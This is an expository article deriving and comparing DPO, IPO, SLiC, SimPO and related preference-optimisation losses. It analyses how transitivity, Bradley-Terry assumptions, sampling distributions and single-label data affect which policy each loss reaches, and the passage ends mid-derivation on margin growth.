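# How reliably DPO, IPO and related losses reach the intended policy when preference data are consistent and transitive

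## What the losses are, and what consistent preferences means

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training shifts the model towards responses like the better one. Developers usually do this after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores responses to predict which ones people will prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to merge these steps into one loss function. The resulting method, DPO, needs only a fixed set of comparisons and ordinary gradient descent, with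 no sampling from the model during training. IPO, SLiC, SimPO and many other losses work on the same kind of data.

The derivations of DPO and IPO each identify one policy as the right answer, but training may not reach it. Circular preferences are an obvious cause of failure. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three can agree with all of those preferences. The losses can also fail when preferences are not circular, for reasons that depend on what each loss computes and on what "consistent" means.

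### From a reward to the DPO loss

A model receives a text prompt x and assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible text response y. In this role, the model is called a policy. The policy starts as a copy of a frozen reference model π_ref, which is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w (the winner) and a rejected response y_l (the loser).

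Rafailov and colleagues begin with the objective that RLHF already used:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation runs over prompts and over responses that π produces, and r(x,y) is the reward. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant β > 0 sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The penalty is included because a reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and because a policy trained without the penalty could end up giving the same high-reward answer every time.

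The objective has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β. Now define a new distribution,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where the normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π_r, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π_r itself: the reference model, with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β.

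Suppose only two responses exist, the reference model assigns them equal probability, and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the solution gives the better response a probability of 73%. At β = 2 it gives 62%, and at β = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the better response.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets round this by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

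r(x,y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. It puts the probability that y₁ beats y₂ at σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference of the rewards matters. Both rewards contain the same term β·log Z(x), since both responses answer the same prompt, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two models whose probabilities anyone can compute. Putting the policy under training, π, in the place of π_r and maximising the likelihood of the observed labels yields the DPO loss:

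L_DPO = −E[log σ(β·h)]

with h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The margin h is the change in the preferred response's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected response. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero. Each pair then pushes the log-probability of its preferred response up and that of its rejected response down, both with weight β·σ(−β·h). This weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

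Dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a term depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, if the reference model gives every response some probability, each such family of rewards corresponds to exactly one policy. However, the derivation assumes the Bradley-Terry model and uses preference probabilities, whereas a developer has only a finite set of labels.

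### IPO, SLiC, SimPO and two relatives

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, keep the margin and change what happens to it. Their loss, IPO, penalises the squared distance of the margin from a fixed number:

L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2β))²]

The factor of one half arises because every labelled pair enters the calculation twice, once as a win for y_w over y_l, where the margin should equal 1/β, and once as a loss for y_l against y_w, where it should equal 0. The average of the two squared errors is, up to a constant, the squared distance from the midpoint. At β = 0.1 the midpoint is 5, so the probability ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one should be e⁵, or about 148, times the ratio under the reference model. A margin of 7 gives the same loss as a margin of 3. IPO does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption.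 Its objective favours a policy that wins often against responses from μ, the distribution from which the compared responses were sampled, under the same KL penalty.

The constants differ between papers. Azar and colleagues write τ for β. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss as (β·h − 1)², which sets the desired margin at 1/β, so its β must be twice as large to describe the same loss. A β of 0.1 gives a margin of 10 in that notation and 5 in the one above.

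SLiC borrows the hinge loss of support vector machines. In the original version by Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, it reads

L_SLiC = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ·log π(y_t|x)

The first term stops affecting training once the preferred response is ahead by δ in log-probability (1.0 in the original experiments). It doesn't use a reference model. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the policy near its starting point by training it to imitate a response y_t, which is taken either from the fine-tuning data or from the best of the model's own samples. Tang and colleagues drop the imitation term and add the reference model to the first term, which gives max(0, 1 − β·h). This is a different loss, but it is also called SLiC.

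In the second version, DPO, IPO and SLiC all become convex functions of the same margin. Tang and colleagues treat them as one family of smooth or piecewise-linear substitutes for counting the pairs that a model orders wrongly. As the margin grows large, the DPO loss keeps falling, the SLiC loss levels off at zero, and the IPO loss starts to rise.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, removes the reference model altogether:

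L_SimPO = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|)·log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π(y_l|x) − γ)]

Here |y| is the number of tokens (word pieces) in a response, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token. Meng and colleagues argue that a model generates text according to something close to this average, while DPO trains on a ratio that plays no part in generation. Dividing by length also matters because a response's total probability falls as it gets longer. Because of the constant γ > 0, the preferred response must lead by a margin before the loss becomes small. The β in the formula only scales the reward and does not penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model; Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to limit drift. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that one can still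 read SimPO as a loss with a uniform reference model.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. *ORPO* (2024) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, without a reference model, by adding to the fine-tuning loss a term that compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the two responses.

### Five conditions that all sound like consistency

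"Consistent" can describe the labels in a dataset or the preferences behind them. A dataset has a finite number of labels, each of which marks one response as the winner. The preferences are probabilities. P(A over B) is the share of comparisons A would win against B if the comparison were repeated many times with new annotators.

Preference data are cycle-free if no chain of "better than" labels leads from a response back to itself. This condition depends only on the labels, and a pair that appears twice with opposite labels violates it.

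Preferences are transitive if their probabilities allow a single ordering of the responses in which the earlier response wins at least half the time in every pair. The win rate can be lower for responses further apart in the ordering. For example, A may beat B nine times in ten and B may beat C nine times in ten, while A beats C only six times in ten.

Strongly transitive preferences exclude that case. If three responses are ranked i, j, k from best to worst, P(i over k) must be at least as large as both P(i over j) and P(j over k), so the preference for the higher-ranked response does not weaken as the two responses get further apart in the ranking.

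In the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a finite reward, and the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their rewards. Odds therefore multiply along the ranking, so the odds between neighboring responses determine the odds for every other pair. If A beats B with odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C with the same odds, A must beat C with odds of 49 to 9.

Preferences are deterministic when every probability is 0 or 1. They can follow a ranking or form a cycle. Azar and colleagues observe that even those that follow a ranking do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, because a win probability of 1 would require an infinite difference in reward.

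The numbers below are made-up cases with three responses, and they show how the conditions on probabilities come apart.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 49/58 (about 0.84) | Bradley-Terry, strongly transitive, transitive |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | strongly transitive, transitive |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | transitive |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | deterministic, strongly transitive, transitive |
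| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | deterministic |

Bradley-Terry preferences are always strongly transitive, and strongly transitive preferences are always transitive, but neither converse holds. The DPO derivation assumes Bradley-Terry, the narrowest of these three classes, while "people's preferences have no cycles" grants only transitivity, the widest. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), whom Azar and colleagues cite, draw this distinction in the title of their work on rating systems for games: "Real-world games are transitive, not additive". Additive means that differences between ratings determine how often each player wins. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, that under Bradley-Terry, if one response beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third "with high probability". This is slightly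 overstated, since with two win rates of 55%, the model gives the first response just under a 60% chance of beating the third.

Even transitive preferences cannot always be expressed by a reward function. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study preferences between distributions over outcomes, which is what a choice between policies amounts to. In their counterexample, someone ranks distributions with no chance of an unacceptable event by average utility, and places every distribution with some chance of it below all of those. This ranking is a total preorder, meaning that it is transitive and any two distributions can be compared. No reward function reproduces it, because a policy with a higher expected reward than another would still have a higher one after a small enough risk of the event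 was added. The problem does not arise when ranking a finite list of single responses, since any such ranking can be represented by numerical rewards. But the KL-regularised objective averages rewards over a policy's responses, which requires a stronger assumption about preferences than that they form a ranking.

Cycle-free data does not imply any of the conditions on probabilities, and most of those conditions do not guarantee cycle-free data. In the first row of the table, a textbook Bradley-Terry case, if one annotator labels each of the three pairs, the labels form a cycle about 15% of the time by chance. In the last row, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, but a dataset that contains only two of the three pairs has no cycle.

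### Why most preference data contain no cycles

Many datasets hold exactly one pair per prompt. A cycle within a prompt needs at least three responses, or two conflicting labels on the same pair, so one label on one pair cannot produce it. Labels for different prompts cannot form a cycle either, because every loss above compares only responses to the same prompt. For some of their training data, Meng and colleagues had the model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a ranking model, and paired the best with the worst. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse datasets of disjoint pairs, in which no response occurs twice, and argue that this simplified picture is close to practice, where each pair has one annotation or at most a few. Data with one labelled pair per prompt contain no cycles whatever the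 annotators prefer, so they cannot be used to check whether those preferences are transitive.

Scores can also produce labels without cycles. If a reward model scores every response and the higher score wins, then whenever A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. This is true for any number of responses per prompt, even if the reward model is bad. It is not guaranteed if labels are sampled with Bradley-Terry probabilities, because the lower-scoring response will then sometimes win when scores are close.

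Zhao and colleagues used two kinds of labelling model that illustrate the limits of this argument. One scored each summary of a document separately. The other compared two summaries and picked one. Without scores to keep its choices consistent, it could in principle have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. They used this second model to judge a knockout tournament. With four candidates, the winners of two first-round matches met in a final, and each match supplied a training pair. A candidate that loses drops out. In a cycle, every member loses to another member, so the last member to drop out would have to lose to a candidate that had already left, which is impossible. The tournament therefore yields cycle-free data even from a judge with cyclic preferences.

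Human labels on several responses to a prompt are the case where cycles can really appear. With three responses and one label on each pair, there are eight possible sets of labels, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Azar and colleagues use one ranking and one cycle as the two basic outcomes in a small example, then run their experiment on the ranking.

Careful annotators do not rule cycles out either. Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over the people who might do the labelling, which makes it a share of votes. Let three annotators rank three responses:

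- the first prefers A to B and B to C;
- the second prefers B to C and C to A;
- the third prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each annotator's preferences are transitive, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a win rate of 2/3. This cycle is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox. The group's preferences are also not deterministic, even though each annotator always answers the same way. If the data had only one pair per prompt, the cycle would not be visible. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot in general identify the types of annotator who made them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

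### Three tests of reliability

A loss can be reliable in different senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Reaching the target policy, the one that a loss should reach according to its own derivation (π_r for DPO), is the strictest test. IPO has a different target, so a policy that is exactly right for one loss counts as an error for the other. SimPO is not derived from the KL-regularised objective, so the test has no clear meaning for it. A low loss is not enough to pass the test, because DPO and IPO depend only on margins, and a margin stays the same if the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by the same factor.

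Ranking responses correctly is a different goal from reaching the target policy, and the two can conflict. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the preferred response the higher probability, and its ranking accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Suppose that the reference model gives the rejected response a probability of 10% and the preferred one 1%, and that annotators favour the preferred response 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry and with β = 1, the DPO target raises the ratio of preferred to rejected from 0.10 to 0.23. The rejected response is still more than four times as likely, so a model that ranked the pair correctly would have missed the target. The target policy ranks this pair correctly only when β is below about 0.37.

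The remaining test is stability during training. One kind of breakdown is likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the preferred response falls even as the margin grows. Another is entropy collapse, in which nearly all probability concentrates on one response. A third occurred when Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC directly on human comparisons of summaries that other models had written. The loss fell, but the model's summaries kept getting longer without settling at a stable length. When the researchers used a ranking model to choose when to stop, the resulting summaries still beat human-written ones in 83% of that model's judgements, close to the 82% to 86% for the versions that trained on the summarizing model's own samples and converged. An unstable run can therefore yield a good model if someone stops it in time, so a good final score is weak evidence that the training was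 stable.

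## Theory: where each loss ends up when preference probabilities are known

Suppose a developer has asked enough people about every pair of responses to know each preference probability exactly. Suppose also that every response takes part in the comparisons and that the policy can assign any probability to each response. These assumptions rule out the effects of noisy labels, missing comparisons and imperfect training. Each loss then has a definite minimum, which a few lines of algebra can find or at least describe.

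Take one prompt with K possible responses. P_ij is the probability that response i beats response j, and P_ii is 1/2 by convention. Both responses in a comparison come independently from the sampling distribution μ, in which response i has probability μ_i. Much of what follows depends on one quantity, the average win rate of a response:

w_i = Σ_j μ_j·P_ij

This is the chance that response i beats a random opponent from μ.

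### DPO under Bradley-Terry preferences

With unlimited data, the DPO loss is a sum over all ordered pairs of responses:

L_DPO = −Σ_ij μ_i·μ_j·P_ij·log σ(β·h_ij)

where h_ij is the margin of i over j. Each pair appears twice, once in each order. Together its two terms form the cross-entropy between the true probability P_ij and σ(β·h_ij), the probability that the policy implies. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two probabilities agree, so the best margin for any single pair is the one at which σ(β·h_ij) = P_ij.

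In general, no policy can achieve this for every pair. With three responses, for example, a policy has two free parameters but must match three pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, P_ij = σ(r_i − r_j), and the RLHF solution π_r has β·h_ij = r_i − r_j for every pair. All the terms therefore reach their minimum at π_r, so DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, as Rafailov and colleagues claimed.

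The sampling distribution does not affect this result. It only weights the terms in the sum, and changing the weights cannot move a point that already minimises every term separately. A dataset of mostly poor responses and a dataset of mostly good ones would lead to the same policy if both were unlimited and left no response out.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO's loss has the same minimum for every sampling distribution μ only under Bradley-Terry preferences. When μ puts almost all its weight on two responses, the policy at the minimum must match the preference probability of that pair almost exactly. If the same policy is the minimum for every μ, it must therefore match every pair. The rewards β·log(π/π_ref) then reproduce every preference probability, which is what the Bradley-Terry model requires. For any other preferences, the policy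 that DPO reaches depends on which responses the developer sampled, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this dependence.

### What DPO reaches when no reward fits

DPO and RLHF remain partly equivalent without the Bradley-Terry assumption. The reward-fitting step of RLHF minimises −Σ_ij μ_i·μ_j·P_ij·log σ(r_i − r_j). Azar and colleagues note that substituting r_i = β·log(π_i/π_ref,i) turns this loss into the DPO loss, with the same value for every policy. Rewards and policies correspond to each other, so the two minima do too. DPO therefore reaches the policy that RLHF would reach with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward, even if that fit is poor. This requires only that a best fit exists, which can fail when the labels for a pair always favour the same response and the fitted rewards become infinite. RLHF with an exact reward fit offers no protection against a wrong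 model of preferences, since it makes the same approximation in a separate step.

The best fit has a simple property. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each r_i is zero, and Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to

Σ_j μ_j·P_ij = Σ_j μ_j·σ(r_i − r_j) for every i.

The left side is the true average win rate w_i, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict. The fitted rewards match every response's average win rate, even where they get individual pairs wrong. The right side is the same increasing function of r_i for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate always receives a higher fitted reward. Relative to the reference model, DPO raises responses in order of their average win rates, and individual pairwise preferences matter only through those averages.

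The link between DPO and RLHF also depends on the assumption that the policy can take any form. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the two optima can differ when the policy is restricted. Real training always restricts it, for example through early stopping, weight decay or the model's limited capacity. The optima can differ because the two objectives share the same best policy overall but measure the shortfall of every other policy differently. Hu and colleagues tested this on three responses with Bradley-Terry preferences, adding the same penalty on the size of the policy to both objectives. Without the penalty, DPO and RLHF gave nearly identical policies, and the distance between them grew considerably as the penalty increased. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is in a language model.

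### IPO's target

Azar and colleagues derive IPO from a more general objective that they call ΨPO:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y over y′))] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. For a given y, averaging Ψ over y′ gives a number, g(y). ΨPO is therefore the KL-regularised RLHF objective with g in place of the reward, and its solution has the same form, proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/β).

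One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the log-odds that y is preferred to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ subtracts the same constant from every reward, so g equals r up to that constant, and the solution is again the RLHF optimum. Azar and colleagues object that log-odds give too much weight to differences between probabilities already close to 1. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% adds as much to the log-odds as a rise from 50% to about 67%.

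IPO uses the probability itself, Ψ(q) = q. Then g(y) is the average win rate, and the target policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/β).

It may seem odd that the IPO loss leads here, because it sets the same desired margin for every labelled pair. The win rates come in through the frequency of the labels. Response i beats j with probability P_ij, and each such label pulls h_ij towards 1/(2β). With probability 1 − P_ij the label goes the other way and pulls it towards −1/(2β). The least-squares compromise for that pair alone would be (2P_ij − 1)/(2β). Now write u_i for log(π_i/π_ref,i), so that h_ij = u_i − u_j. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero averages these compromises over the opponents of response i:

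u_i − ū = Σ_j μ_j·(2P_ij − 1)/(2β) = (w_i − 1/2)/β

where ū is the average of u under μ. It is the same for every response and disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one, which leaves the target above. (Chen and colleagues give the same formula with the inverse of this β.) The averaging relies on both responses coming independently from the same μ. If a developer always pairs the best of several samples with the worst, the minimum is generally a different policy.

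Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the formula lets IPO multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/β), whereas the fitted rewards in DPO have no upper limit. Unlike the DPO target, the IPO target also depends on the sampling distribution when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that, under this model, A beats B and B beats C with a probability of 70% each, the reference model is uniform, and β = 0.1. With even sampling, the IPO target gives A, B and C 84%, 14% and 2%, while the DPO target gives A 99.98%. If C makes up 80% of the samples and A and B 10% each, IPO favours A over B by 4.8 to 1; if A makes up 80% instead, the ratio is 7.0 to 1. For DPO it is about 4,800 to 1 in both cases. Using the same β for both losses therefore does not give the same strength of regularisation.

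Both targets multiply the reference model by a factor that depends on the preferences, and Hu and colleagues consider this a weakness. They want a policy that, as β approaches zero, reproduces the proportions in which people favour the responses, for example 60%, 30% and 10% for three responses with Bradley-Terry strengths of 6, 3 and 1. They prove that DPO and IPO instead put all the probability on the top response in that limit, and that no loss of the same general form can reproduce the proportions there. They also prove that such a loss cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is bad while leaving it unchanged on prompts where the reference model already has the ideal proportions. If the reference model starts at 60%, 30% and 10%, DPO at β = 1 moves it to 78%, 20% and 2%. The RLHF objective rewards a shift towards better responses however good the original mixture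 was, so a developer who accepts that objective has no reason to object to this shift.

### An order that both losses reverse

Suppose response 1 beats response 2 with probability 51% and response 3 with probability 60%, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 99%. These preferences are transitive, with the order 1, 2, 3, but not strongly transitive, because response 1 beats response 3 less often than response 2 does.

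With even sampling, the average win rates of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.537, 0.660 and 0.303. Response 2 comes first because it wins almost every comparison with response 3, while response 1 wins both of its comparisons by smaller margins. DPO's fitted rewards follow the same order and imply that response 1 beats response 2 only 36% of the time, when the true figure is 51%. With a uniform reference model, the targets are as follows.

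| Response | Average win rate | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 22% | 0.3% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.660 | 76% | 99.7% | 57% |
| 3 | 0.303 | 2% | below 0.001% | 11% |

With a uniform reference model, tuning β changes how far apart the responses are but not their order, which depends only on the average win rates. RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons would give the same results as the DPO column. The log-odds version of ΨPO also puts response 2 first, but it no longer matches DPO because it separates responses 1 and 2 by 1.37 units of reward instead of DPO's 0.57.

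Sampling can restore the order. For any three responses, the difference between the first two win rates is

w_1 − w_2 = (μ_1 + μ_2)·(P_12 − 1/2) − μ_3·(P_23 − P_13).

The first term is the advantage of response 1 in the direct contest, and the second is the advantage of response 2 against their common opponent. With the numbers above, response 1 leads only if response 3 makes up less than 2.5% of the samples. If responses 2 and 3 are sampled equally often, response 1 must therefore make up more than 95% of the samples. Around 90% of all comparisons would then pair response 1 with a copy of itself and provide no information about preferences. Even so, response 1's win rate can never exceed response 2's by more than 0.01, so at β = 0.1 its odds against response 2 are at most 1.1 to 1.

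### Which preferences keep their order

Chen and colleagues show that such reversals can occur under any fixed μ, not just even sampling. A response that beats each of the others more than half the time is called a Condorcet winner, and for any fixed μ they construct transitive preferences under which IPO fails to put it first. However rarely response 3 appears, the second term in the formula for w_1 − w_2 outweighs the first if response 1 beats both others by a small enough margin and response 2 almost always beats response 3. They set P_12 and P_13 to 1/2 + μ_3/4 and P_23 to 1 − μ_3/4, which puts response 2 ahead by μ_3·(μ_1 + μ_2)/4. With even sampling, the probabilities are 58%, 58% and 92%, and the win rates are 0.556 for response 1 and 0.611 for response 2.

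The sampling distribution also affects how far the best response falls in the ranking. In another of their constructions, response 1 beats every other response by a tiny amount, and among the rest the better response nearly always wins. If almost all samples are copies of response 4, responses 2 and 3 win nearly every comparison and response 1 wins just over half, so it ranks third. Depending on which response μ concentrates on, response 1 can take any position except last. A Condorcet winner cannot rank last under any μ that includes every response, because the average of all win rates under μ is exactly 1/2 and the winner's own rate is higher.

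A developer who knew the preferences could choose μ to suit them. Chen and colleagues prove that some μ ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. If nearly all samples are copies of the winner, its win rate is close to 1/2, while every other response usually loses to it and so has a lower win rate. They extend the result to preferences with cycles at the top. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group. By a minimax argument, there is a mixture of its members against which each member wins at least half the time and every outsider wins less than half the time. Sampling almost entirely from that mixture therefore ranks every member above every outsider.

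They argue that such sampling is plausible because people and well-trained models produce good responses more often than bad ones. The example above gives some reason to doubt this, because the best response had to make up more than 95% of the samples when the others were equally common. Choosing μ deliberately also requires estimating the preferences that the data were supposed to reveal. Chen and colleagues suggest methods that estimate preferences while choosing which comparisons to make, but leave the design of such a procedure to future work.

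Even complete knowledge of the preference probabilities may not be enough to get the full order right. Chen and colleagues prove that for some transitive preferences, no μ that includes all the responses gives the correct full order. The four-response case below shows how this happens. Each entry is the probability that the response on the left beats the one at the top.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
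| 1 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| 2 | | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | | | 9/16 |

Every entry is above 1/2, so the order is 1, 2, 3, 4. Response 1 beats response 2 directly but does worse than response 2 against responses 3 and 4. Its win rate is at least as high as response 2's only if responses 1 and 2 together make up at least half of the samples. Response 3 beats response 4 directly but does worse than response 4 against responses 1 and 2. Its win rate is at least as high as response 4's only if responses 3 and 4 together make up at least two thirds of the samples. No μ can satisfy both requirements, so IPO always reverses at least one of these two pairs.

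Strong transitivity rules all of this out. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO then preserves the order for every μ. The reason is that if i ranks above j, response i does at least as well as j against every opponent k:

- If k ranks below both, strong transitivity directly requires that i beats k at least as often as j does.
- If k ranks above both, it requires that k beats j at least as often as it beats i.
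- If k lies between them, i beats k at least half the time and j beats k at most half the time.
- If k is i or j itself, one of the two probabilities is 1/2 by convention, and the other is on the correct side of it.

The weighted average for i is at least as high as for j, whatever weights μ puts on the opponents. Strong transitivity is also necessary for the order to hold under every μ. If it fails for some three responses, a lower-ranked response does better than a higher-ranked one against the third, and concentrating the samples on that third response reverses the order of the other two.

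Chen and colleagues state these order results for IPO. The same results hold for DPO when a best fit exists, because its fitted rewards have the same order as the average win rates. Chen and colleagues also prove a result for DPO when preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model and the fitted rewards are far apart. In that case, a small shift towards more even sampling reduces a weighted average of the gaps between responses. A shift towards sampling the response with the lowest fitted reward has a similar effect.

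If the reference model is not uniform, all these statements apply to each response's gain over the reference model, not to its final rank.

### Average wins or pairwise wins

Whether it is a mistake to put response 2 first depends on how we define the best response. Voting theorists have argued over this question since the eighteenth century. Condorcet held that a candidate who beats every other candidate in a direct contest should win. Borda's method gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, and elects the candidate with the most points. If μ samples responses evenly, a response's average win rate is its Borda score on a different scale. Any other μ gives a weighted Borda score, in which beating a frequently sampled opponent counts for more than beating a rarely sampled one.

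If the probabilities in the worked example are shares of annotators who each rank the three responses, one group of 100 annotators that produces them is:

| Annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 39 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The Borda scores of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 111, 148 and 41. Response 1 wins both direct contests, but it beats response 2 by only 51 to 49, and 39 people rank it last, while only one person ranks response 2 last. A developer who has to serve all 100 people could reasonably prefer response 2. Putting response 2 first also lowers ranking accuracy only slightly. On evenly sampled pairs of different responses, the order 1, 2, 3 agrees with 70.0% of the labels, and the order 2, 1, 3 agrees with 69.3%.

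Borda's method looks worse in other cases. Suppose 66 annotators rank the responses 1, 2, 3 and another 34 rank them 2, 3, 1. Response 1 is the first choice of almost two thirds of the annotators, yet it scores 132 points to response 2's 134. This is close to the worst case for three evenly sampled responses and annotators who each have a consistent ranking, because response 2 cannot outscore response 1 once two thirds of the annotators prefer response 1 to response 2.

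The dependence on μ is harder to defend. In the 51–60–99 example, removing response 3 from the comparisons makes response 1 the most likely again, with probability 52.5% under IPO at β = 0.1, even though the preference between responses 1 and 2 hasn't changed. Elections have rules about who may stand, but μ is often a by-product of whichever model wrote the responses. If an update makes that model produce fewer bad answers, the losses may rank the good answers differently.

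The average win rate has a clear meaning when μ is a baseline that the developer wants to beat. It is the share of comparisons with the baseline that a response would win. Developers often evaluate trained models in a similar way. Hu and colleagues, for example, report how often their models' answers beat the preferred responses in the dataset. If the goal is to beat the baseline, putting response 2 first is correct.

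A developer who wants the Condorcet winner needs a different objective. Nash learning from human feedback maximizes a policy's win rate against its worst-case opponent, so it doesn't depend on a fixed μ. Chen and colleagues report a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that, without a KL penalty, this method selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the worked example, it would choose response 1, which wins at least 51% of the time against either alternative.

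## Theory and small experiments: one label per pair of responses

Developers don't know the preference probabilities that the last section took as given, and for most pairs they have only one label. The losses use the share of labels a response won as the probability that people prefer it, and with one label that share is always 0 or 1.

### Why DPO has no minimum

Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time. A single label makes that preference look universal, or, one time in five, makes the opposite preference look universal. It also can't distinguish a preference of 51% from one of 99%. With three labels per pair, all of them still agree 52% of the time, and with five, 33%.

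For a pair with one label, the DPO loss is −log σ(β·h), where h is the margin. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. If the preferred response had instead won four labels out of five, the loss would have its minimum at h = (log 4)/β, or about 1.39/β, and a larger β would keep the policy closer to the reference model. With unanimous labels the log-odds are infinite, so a larger β does not make the optimal margin finite.

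Fisch and colleagues prove this for datasets of disjoint pairs when the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every margin then goes to infinity for any β > 0. They point out that β can slow the approach to this solution but can't change the solution itself. The loss also doesn't determine where the lost probability goes, and it can go to responses outside the dataset. Hu and colleagues encounter the same problem in their result about DPO at very small β, which requires every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1. They warn that a dataset with two responses and one label per prompt violates this condition.

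DPO has no finite minimum on any dataset whose labels contain no cycles, however many responses each prompt has. Without cycles, some ranking of the responses agrees with every label. If each response gets a score that follows this ranking, multiplying all the scores by a larger and larger number makes every margin grow and the total loss approach zero. Cyclic labels can give DPO a finite minimum. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the three margins must add up to zero, and the loss is smallest when all three are zero, as they are at the reference model. In general, a finite minimum exists only if any two responses linked by comparisons are also linked by a chain of "better than" labels in each direction.

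A language model shares its parameters across prompts instead of having a separate one for each response, so conflicting labels on similar prompts might have the same effect as conflicting labels on a single pair. Fisch and colleagues argue that a model could still fit each label separately, because policies can have billions of parameters, far more than the number of labelled pairs. They seem right that a model could do this, but whether it does in a given run depends on how long the run lasts.

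### How fast the margin grows

Two responses and plain gradient descent are enough to work out the speed. Let the policy have one free logit for each response, θ_w and θ_l, which a softmax turns into probabilities, and let the reference model give both responses 50%. The margin is then h = θ_w − θ_l. Gradient descent raises θ_w at the rate β·σ(−β·h) and lowers θ_l at the same rate. Write t for the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small steps,

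dh/dt = 2β·σ(−β·h) = 2β/(1 + e^(β·h)).

Starting from h = 0, the solution satisfies

β·h + e^(β·h) = 1 + 2β²·t.

The exponential soon outweighs the other term on the left, which leaves

h ≈ (1/β)·log(2β²·t).

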